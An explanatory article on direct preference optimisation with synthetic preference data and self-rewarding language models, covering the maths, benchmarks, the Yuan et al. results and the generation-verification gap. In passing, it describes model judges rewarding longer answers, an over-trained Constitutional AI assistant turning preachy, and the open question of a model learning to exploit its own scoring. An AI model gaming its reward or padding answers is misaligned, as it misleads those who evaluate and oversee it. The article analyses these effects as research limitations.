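# Fully synthetic preference data for direct preference optimisation, and self-rewarding language models

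## Preference training and what makes its data synthetic

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked better than the other, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with human comparisons in mind, but it doesn't require them, because a language model can write both responses and judge which is better. The data are fully synthetic when a model does both. If the judge is the model being trained, the method is self-rewarding, a term from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

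Much of the appeal of synthetic preference data is its low cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. However, a model trained on its own judgements may reinforce its own mistakes.

### From demonstrations to preferences

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so the next step is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more likely, by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives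 the whole response. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

SFT shows the model only what to imitate, while a preference pair also shows it what to avoid. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. Preference data became popular in large part because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

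Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two stages. The first fits a reward model $r(x,y)$, a separate model that gives each response a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

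Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the second stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the average score. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of its starting point. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ. Without the penalty, the language model could move towards responses the reward model was not trained to score, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

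The procedure needs a lot of memory. With PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for it, developers must hold four models in memory at once: the model under training, the reference model, the reward model and a fourth that estimates expected reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

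$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

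$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective keeps the trained model close to the reference model. $\hat r_\theta$ is an implicit reward, which is positive for a response that is more probable under the trained model than under the reference model and negative for one that is less probable. The model being trained therefore also serves as a reward model. The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

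The gradient, which determines each training step, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The $\sigma$ factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model's output could become degenerate.

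Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of a pair's chosen response by 2 nats (natural-log units) and lowered that of the rejected response by 3. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as probable, and the rejected response about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, the loss is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.378$. Before the first step, the model and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0, the loss about 0.693 and the weight 0.5. The pair therefore has less weight in the gradient now than it did at the start.

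Two variations on the example matter for synthetic data. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 1 nat and the rejected one's by 6, the margin would still be 0.5, because the loss depends only on the gap. The loss can therefore fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the labeller had instead marked the original pair the wrong way round, the margin would be −0.5, the loss about 0.974 and the weight about 0.622. A wrong label that contradicts what the model has learnt thus gets more weight in the gradient than a right one that agrees with it. The formula has no term for who supplied the label or how reliable they are.

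### Who supplies the prompts, responses and labels

Every preference pair needs a prompt, two responses and a label. People, a stronger model or the model being trained can supply any of these. A separate reward model can also supply labels, as can a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code.

In ordinary RLHF, a model already writes the responses. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes both responses in a pair and people choose between them. Preference data is therefore fully synthetic only if the label also comes from a model and, on the strictest reading, the prompt does too. Self-rewarding concerns only who judges. It is narrower in that the judge must be the model being trained, and looser in that it does not require the prompts or responses to be synthetic.

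| Responses from | Labels from | Fully synthetic? | Self-rewarding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | No | No |
| Model under training | People | No | No |
| Any model | Stronger model | Yes | No |
| Model under training | Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| People | Model under training | No | Yes |
| Model under training | Model under training | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is debatable because a reward model usually learns from human preferences, so its labels indirectly reflect them. Yuan and colleagues likewise note that the reward signal in RLHF generally already comes, in a sense, from a model. "Fully synthetic" therefore describes what produced the pairs, not whether the system depends on human judgement. Even self-rewarding models have generally had some human-written seed data before their first round.

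### From AI feedback to iterative DPO

Preference training used AI labels before DPO existed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and fine-tuned on the rewrites. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of responses, and a separate feedback model picked the less harmful one according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16. They trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the full dataset combined AI and human labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than the assistants trained on human feedback, though with too much training it became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers.

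Lee and colleagues ran the missing direct comparison by training one model with AI labels and another with human labels, then asking people to compare each with the same SFT baseline. On summarisation, people preferred the AI-feedback model 71% of the time and the human-feedback model 73%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI labels came from a much larger model than the one being trained, but with a labeller of the same size the summarisation figure was still 68%. In one dialogue experiment, the labeller and the starting model were the same checkpoint, and the labeller scored responses directly during reinforcement learning. People preferred the trained model to the baseline 66% of the time. This setup is very nearly self-rewarding, except that the scoring copy stayed frozen while the other copy was trained.

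*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. How well the method works then depends on how closely the AI probability matches the human one, and on how the AI's bias carries through training.

DPO raised a different problem because its dataset is fixed. As the model changes, the pairs become less representative of what it writes, and training does not directly make good responses more likely if they are missing from the data, a limitation that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) discuss as a matter of coverage in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed an extension, iterative DPO, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model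 on human preference pairs, had it write four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, and scored these with a fixed reward model that had also been trained on human preferences. They paired the best and worst response to each prompt, then ran a second round of training on the old and new pairs together. The share of test prompts on which a model judge preferred the resulting model's responses to those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, a modest gain averaged over three runs.

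SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) uses no preference judgements. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) had the model write its own response to each prompt in an ordinary SFT dataset. The dataset's response always counts as chosen and the model's as rejected. Their loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model and 50,000 prompts, they raised its average on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. This is what the theory predicts, because the model has nothing left to learn once its responses are indistinguishable from the dataset's. The dataset therefore limits how much the model can improve.

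In the experiment, the chosen responses that Chen and colleagues describe as human came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated through OpenAI's interface. In practice, the model was learning to prefer a stronger model's text to its own. A fixed rule supplied the labels, so the method was not self-rewarding. The self-rewarding procedure of 2024 kept the loop of iterative DPO but replaced the fixed reward model with the current model's own scores.

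### Win rates and the three usual benchmarks

Most of this work reports results as a win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed comparison model. The judge is usually another language model, though Lee and colleagues used human judges in their experiments. If the judge gives a probability $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ of preferring the model's response $z_m$ to the comparison model's response $z_b$ on prompt $x$, the win rate is 100 times the average of $f$ over the prompts, and 50% means the judge favours neither model on average.

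Model judges tend to favour longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the comparison response, and how difficult the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions:

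$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the fitted general strengths of the model and the comparison model, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ are the two models' sensitivities to difficulty. The result estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers. Asking one version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed moved its plain win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

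Those figures come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions chosen to resemble what users typed into a public chatbot demo. It measures how favourably GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, rates a model's answers compared with GPT-4 Turbo's own.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and used a language model to keep those that were specific, complex and required expertise. The 500 that remain are mostly technical problems. A model judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. The final score is again a win rate.

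In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10 without comparing it to another model's answer. The questions are multi-turn and range from mathematics and coding to writing and roleplay. The main justification for using such judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But MT-Bench is poor at distinguishing similar models. Li and colleagues found that it could confidently separate only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard.

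## The original self-rewarding procedure and its results

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues proposed having a language model judge its own answers, in the hope that training would improve both its answers and its judgement. Their motivation was that people find answers harder to compare as language models write longer and more expert ones. A reward model trained on human comparisons inherits the mistakes in them, and because developers usually freeze it, it does not improve while the language model does.

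Yuan and colleagues started from Meta's pretrained Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, which they label $M_0$. Supervised fine-tuning on seed data produced $M_1$. $M_1$ then wrote and scored responses to new prompts, and DPO on the resulting pairs produced $M_2$. Repeating this process with $M_2$ produced $M_3$. They count $M_1$ as the first iteration, although it involved only supervised fine-tuning, so their three iterations contain two self-rewarding rounds.

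### Seed data for answering and judging

The seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 opening exchanges in English, keeping only the highest-ranked responses. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on these examples alone to serve as the SFT baseline in their comparisons.

Yuan and colleagues trained $M_1$ on the same 3,200 examples and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example contains a request to grade a response, a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has several ranked responses to some prompts but no justifications or scores, so the SFT baseline generated those. They kept an evaluation only if its scores ranked the responses in the same order as the human rankings. Many of the scores were 4, so they discarded some of those examples to make the scores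 more balanced.

The grading instructions ask the judge to add up points. A response earns a point for each of the following:

- giving some relevant information
- covering a substantial part of the question
- answering the basic elements of the question in a useful way
- being a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer in the voice of an AI assistant
- being expert, engaging and free of anything superfluous

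The judge justifies its total score in up to 100 words and then states it. Yuan and colleagues chose this format after a multiple-choice scale did much worse. In one of the judging examples, a user asks the assistant who it is, and the respondent admits to being a human pretending to be an assistant. The response gets only one point, for relevance. None of the criteria directly covers whether a response is true, though the mention of expert knowledge comes close.

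### One prompt through a round

Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's chat version of the same base model, generates the new prompts, rather than $M_1$. Given eight example prompts, six from the seed data and two that it generated earlier, it might generate "Why does my wooden door stick in summer, and how do I fix it?" Automatic filters then remove prompts that closely resemble existing ones, contain certain keywords or have an unsuitable length.

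$M_1$ writes four responses, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ. It then grades each response three times, because its scores vary from one attempt to the next, and the average of the three becomes the response's score. For the door prompt, the results might look like this:

| Response | Three scores | Average | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: damp air swells the wood, so plane the edge | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | None |
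| B: the same explanation, six numbered steps and a summary | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | Chosen |
| C: "Plane the edge" | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Rejected |
| D: the same explanation, with advice to wait for dry weather first | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | None |

The responses with the highest and lowest average scores form the preference pair. If those averages are equal, the prompt produces no pair. Each prompt requires sixteen generations, four for the responses and twelve for the evaluations.

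DPO uses only the order of B and C, not the two-point gap between their scores, so it would treat a pair with averages of 4.67 and 4.33 the same way. The order depends entirely on how accurately $M_1$ scores the responses. If $M_1$ missed an error in one of B's six steps, training would still make B more probable.

After all the prompts had gone through these steps, Yuan and colleagues trained $M_1$ on the pairs with $\beta = 0.1$ to obtain $M_2$. The first round used about 5,000 prompts and yielded 3,964 pairs. The second started from $M_2$, used about 15,000 new prompts and yielded 6,942 pairs. The share of prompts that produced a usable pair fell from about 79% to 46%. Equal scores are the only reason Yuan and colleagues give for discarding a pair, so $M_2$ probably gave its own responses equal scores more often than $M_1$ had.

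Even the pairs that are kept can contain similar responses. In one pair from the first round, the prompt is a request for tips on taking better smartphone photos. Both responses are numbered lists of the same eight tips in almost the same order. The chosen response also names three photo-editing apps and ends with a paragraph of general encouragement, and the rejected response has neither. This is only one example, but a judge that regularly prefers such additions will train the model to write longer responses.

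### What came from outside the model

The model being trained wrote and labelled every response in the preference pairs. The rest of the procedure relied on people and two other models.

| Input | Source | What it determined |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 instruction examples | Volunteers | How the model answered at the start |
| Filter on the judging examples | Human rankings | How the model judged at the start |
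| Grading instructions | The research team | What counted as a good response |
| Prompts in both rounds | Llama 2-Chat 70B | What the model practised on |
| Choice of checkpoint | Claude 2 | When DPO training stopped |

Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat to write the new prompts mostly for convenience. Using a fixed model made filtering simpler and let them prepare all the prompts in advance. To test whether the trained models could write the prompts instead, they gave 30 sets of example prompts to $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ and read the outputs. All three models wrote new prompts every time, but $M_2$ and $M_3$ tended to answer them as well, so a developer would have to trim the output.

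During training, the team saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous one. With 16 pairs per step, one pass over the first round's data takes about 248 steps, so Claude 2 compared checkpoints little more than once per pass. These comparisons cannot have taught the model much, but the team could use them to stop a run before the answers got worse. A developer who repeats the procedure without an outside judge loses that protection.

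The preference pairs were fully synthetic even by the strictest definition, but the system relied on about 4,800 seed examples written by people or filtered using human rankings.

### Changes in the model's answers

The main results for each model are below. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and Natural Questions contains factual queries.

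| Measure | SFT baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Mean length on AlpacaEval 2 (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, overall | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |
| HellaSwag | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 |
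| GSM8K | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The AlpacaEval 2 win rate doubled over the two rounds, reaching 20.44% for $M_3$. This was higher than several leading models of the time, including Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). Llama 2-Chat 70B is a more informative comparison because Meta built it from the same base model with over a million human preference annotations. It scored 13.87%, between $M_1$ and $M_2$.

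Yuan and colleagues also compared their models with one another on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the comparison counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. $M_1$ and the SFT baseline were almost level, winning 30.5% and 30.9% of comparisons, which suggests that learning to judge had not harmed the model's answers. $M_2$ beat $M_1$ by 55.5% to 11.7%, and $M_3$ beat $M_2$ by 47.7% to 12.5%. Against the SFT baseline, $M_3$ won 62.5% of comparisons and lost 9.8%.

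These figures all rely on a model judge, so the team ran a small human check. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 of the prompts without knowing which model had written them, and a majority vote decided each comparison.

| Comparison with the SFT baseline | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| $M_2$ | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| $M_3$ | 66% | 16% | 18% |

The human verdicts support the main result. $M_3$ won 33 prompts against the SFT baseline and lost 9, which is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence for the second round is weaker, because $M_3$ won only five more prompts than $M_2$ and the researchers did not compare the two directly. The human result for $M_1$ is also less favourable than GPT-4's. The researchers preferred the SFT baseline on 23 prompts and $M_1$ on 14. With so few prompts that gap could be chance, but only GPT-4's verdicts support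 the claim that training on judging examples did not make the model worse at following instructions.

The most obvious reason for caution is that the mean answer grew to 2.3 times its original length while the win rate grew to 2.1 times its original level. The win rates are not corrected for the judge's likely preference for longer answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a factor in their results. Their human comparison does not rule this out, because the researchers judged the same longer answers and people can favour length too. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from better content.

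The gains were also uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, the combined score for humanities, science, extraction, roleplay and writing rose from 8.55 for $M_1$ to 9.10 for $M_3$, while the combined score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. The score for reasoning alone rose from 4.35 to 4.80, still below the SFT baseline's 5.30. On AlpacaEval 2, win rates rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. They also suggest the seed prompts as a cause, because few of them are reasoning tasks. Llama 2-Chat imitated those prompts when generating new ones, so the models had little reasoning to practise on in either round.

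Yuan and colleagues describe performance on standard benchmarks with fixed answers as roughly unchanged. That is fair for most of the individual scores, but scores fell from $M_1$ to $M_3$ on seven of the nine benchmarks. The largest drop was on the easier ARC questions, from 78.14 to 72.35. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed flat, and one other benchmark rose by less than a point.

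"Self-Rewarding Language Models" offers two explanations for the lower benchmark scores. The first is that the training prompts had little to do with these tasks, and earlier work on RLHF had found similar losses. The second is that five of the nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, score the probability a model gives to each option, which is different from writing a helpful answer. The second explanation does not apply to GSM8K or Natural Questions, where the model has to produce the answer. $M_3$ scored about 2.6 points lower than $M_1$ on GSM8K and 3.6 points lower on Natural Questions.

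### Changes in the model's judgement

Yuan and colleagues also make the more unusual claim that the model became a better judge. They tested this on held-out Open Assistant prompts, each with an average of 2.85 ranked responses, by checking how often the model's scores ranked a pair of responses in the same order as people had.

| Measure | SFT baseline | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
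| Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking identical to the human one | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Responses scored 5 that people ranked top | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

Most of the improvement in pairwise agreement came before self-rewarding began. The judging examples, filtered using human rankings, added 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-rewarding rounds together added another 3.0, even though neither round included new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading a response is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. In the second round, one of the other two measures did not change and the other fell slightly.

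The test also differs from the model's task in training. Open Assistant's responses come from different people and vary widely, whereas in a self-rewarding round the model ranks four of its own responses. The two lists of photography tips suggest how similar those can be. A model that agrees with people on 80% of Open Assistant pairs may do considerably worse on its own responses, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure human agreement on those.

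### Removing the judging examples or the rejected responses

Yuan and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. In the first, they left out the judging examples and started the rounds from the SFT baseline. This model did not always give its score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4, so almost every prompt led to tied or unreadable scores. With the same number of prompts, the first round produced 541 pairs instead of 3,964, and the second produced 429 instead of 6,942.

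The models from these two rounds still improved on the SFT baseline, but they were far behind $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the gap widened in the second round. The judging examples clearly mattered, but the ablation doesn't show why, because the models with judging examples had both more accurate labels and many times more data. A run with $M_1$'s labels but only 541 pairs would have separated the two effects.

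The second ablation kept the self-scores but dropped the rejected responses. Yuan and colleagues collected 11,254 responses that the model had given a perfect 5, added them to the seed data and ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They tried different weightings of the old and new examples, but none helped. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%.

One reason may be that fine-tuning on good responses alone gives the model nothing to avoid. Another may be that DPO only needs to know which of two responses is better, and $M_1$'s scores were more useful for that than for certifying a single response. Only 41.5% of the responses to which $M_1$ gave a 5 were also the ones people ranked top. With 2.85 responses per prompt, picking at random would succeed about 35% of the time, so a perfect score was weak evidence that a response was the best available. The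 same model put pairs in the human order 78.7% of the time. The ablation changed both the training method and the use of the scores, so it does not show which mattered more.

### Can self-judging raise the ceiling?

Yuan and colleagues begin by arguing that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback. Labels from people are only as good as human judgement, and a reward model cannot improve without more of these labels. But if a model's judgement improves as it trains, each round starts with better labels than the last. They call this a kind of virtuous circle and argue that it could raise the limit on how far a model can improve.

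The less ambitious form of the argument is that a self-rewarding model becomes a better judge than any reward model that could have been trained on the same seed data. The rise in agreement from 78.7% to 81.7%, with no new human labels, is some evidence for this. But Yuan and colleagues did not train a conventional reward model on the same rankings for comparison.

The ambitious form of the claim is that the model's judgement eventually surpasses that of people. The experiment could not have shown this, because it measured judgement by agreement with human rankings. A model that judged better than people would be marked down whenever it was right and they were wrong.

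Both forms depend on a better judge leading to a better model, but the experiment did not isolate this step either. $M_3$ learnt from a slightly better judge than $M_2$ did, but also from 75% more pairs. Yuan and colleagues did not run the natural control, which would be to label the second round's responses with a frozen copy of $M_1$ and see whether the resulting model was any worse than $M_3$.

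*Self-Rewarding Language Models* acknowledges most of its limits. The first version describes the results as preliminary and reports only three iterations in a single setting. The paper does not evaluate safety, and the grading instructions do not mention it, so a harmful answer that was helpful and well organised could score highly. The paper suggests that the model could also judge safety and might get better at this over the rounds, but does not test this. It also leaves open whether the model could learn to exploit its own scoring.

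The version Yuan and colleagues published in July 2024 adds one more round, which brought the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 22.97%. The three self-rewarding rounds produced gains of 5.44, 5.06 and 2.53 percentage points, and Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off. These gains give no sign that improvement accelerates from round to round, though three rounds are limited evidence, particularly because the first used a third as many prompts as the second.

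The original procedure was tested in a single setting, and its results did not carry over reliably to newer models. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, some runs improved and others collapsed, depending largely on how accurately the model judged its own answers at the start.

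## Testing whether a model can learn from its own judgements

A developer can measure how well a model judges its own answers before training it on those judgements. This is worth doing because it isn't obvious that self-labelling should help. The model receives no new facts or outside correction, and the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that self-training cannot create information the model did not already have.

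Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that a model may contain information it cannot easily use. It might write a good answer only once in ten attempts and still identify it as good, just as a person can check a completed sudoku much faster than they can solve one. Training on the answers that pass the check makes them more frequent, so the model can produce in one attempt what used to require generating many answers and filtering them.

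### When filtering helps

Suppose a model answers each question in a set correctly 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 48 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 71% of accepted answers are right. If training reproduces the accepted answers faithfully, accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points. If the judge instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, it accepts 48 right ones and 32 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 60%. If it accepts 90% of wrong answers, accuracy falls to 57%.

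In general, if $p$ is the accuracy before filtering, $p'$ the accuracy among accepted answers, and $a$ and $b$ the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

The improvement in accuracy depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. A strict judge that accepts 8% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones improves accuracy as much as the first judge did, though it throws away most of the data.

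DPO needs pairs, so suppose we draw two answers to the same question and keep the pair when the judge accepts one and rejects the other. With the first judge, the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong in about 44% of these pairs, and the reverse is true in 11%. In the remaining 45%, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the label carries no information about correctness. With the judge that accepts 80% of right and wrong answers alike, correctly ordered and reversed pairs are equally common.

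The example assumes the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. A model that always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong has the same overall accuracy, but even a perfect judge could not help it, because it never gives both a right and a wrong answer to the same question for the judge to choose between.

A second round also gains less than the formula suggests. Applying the same ratio again would raise accuracy from 71% to 79%. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, however, a perfectly trained model writes only answers the judge accepts after the first round, so there is nothing left to filter. Any further gain has to come from a change in the judge or from answers that the first round did not contain.

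### Measuring the gap before training

The gain from filtering is the generation-verification gap, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define in *Mind the Gap*. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s responses, and let $f[w]$ be the same model with each response reweighted according to the judge's score. Then

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f)$$

The weight $w$ depends on the training method. For filtering, $w$ is 1 for responses above a threshold score and 0 for those below it. For reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$, $w$ is $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, the same factor that appears in the derivation of DPO. Training then improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever the model loses in imitating the reweighted responses.

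An absolute gap puts strong models at a disadvantage, because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest possible gain. In the worked example, the relative gap is 10.6 out of a possible 40, or about 26%. A model that improved from 95% to 96.3% would have about the same relative gap.

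Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 responses to each question, having the model judge each response once, and comparing the accuracy of the accepted responses with that of all 128. They used 1,320 test questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, which required about 169,000 responses and as many judgements for each model and judging method. They tested pretrained models without fine-tuning so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison.

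Measuring the gap directly is more informative than training the model and looking at its score, because training can raise the score for reasons other than self-judgement. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by more than the gap after the first round. The extra improvement came from the models learning to put their answers in the format that the benchmark expected.

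The test needs an answer key, which open-ended prompts don't have. For open-ended prompts, a developer would have to ask people to compare pairs of the model's own responses, then count how often the model's judgements match theirs. The agreement figures from Yuan and colleagues can't replace this comparison because they weren't measured on the model's own responses.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

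Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder problems. They compared several ways of judging. In multiple choice, the score is the probability the model gives the word "Correct". In chain-of-thought judging, the model writes a justification before giving a verdict or a score out of 10. They also ran knockout tournaments between responses.

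For small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama 2 7B, they report gaps at or below zero with nearly all judging methods, even though the models solved some of the problems. An exception is Qwen-2 0.5B, which has a gap of 3.39 points with multiple choice in their comparison of combined judging methods, although its chain-of-thought gaps are below one point. Medium and large models always had a positive gap with chain-of-thought judging, but some, including Llama 3 8B, had none with certain forms of multiple choice. A developer who finds no gap should therefore try another way of judging before giving up on the model.

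With chain-of-thought scores, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a different rate in each model family. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and models with higher accuracy did not generally have larger gaps, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether self-labelling will work.

They separated answering from judging by having one model judge another's answers. Stronger judges produced larger gaps, and stronger answerers produced smaller ones, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot. In self-rewarding training both abilities change at once, so the judge has to improve to keep the gap from shrinking. In their repeated training on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

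The gap also depends on the task, as seen in Qwen-2's results on factual questions from Natural Questions and on 4×4 sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Natural Questions: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
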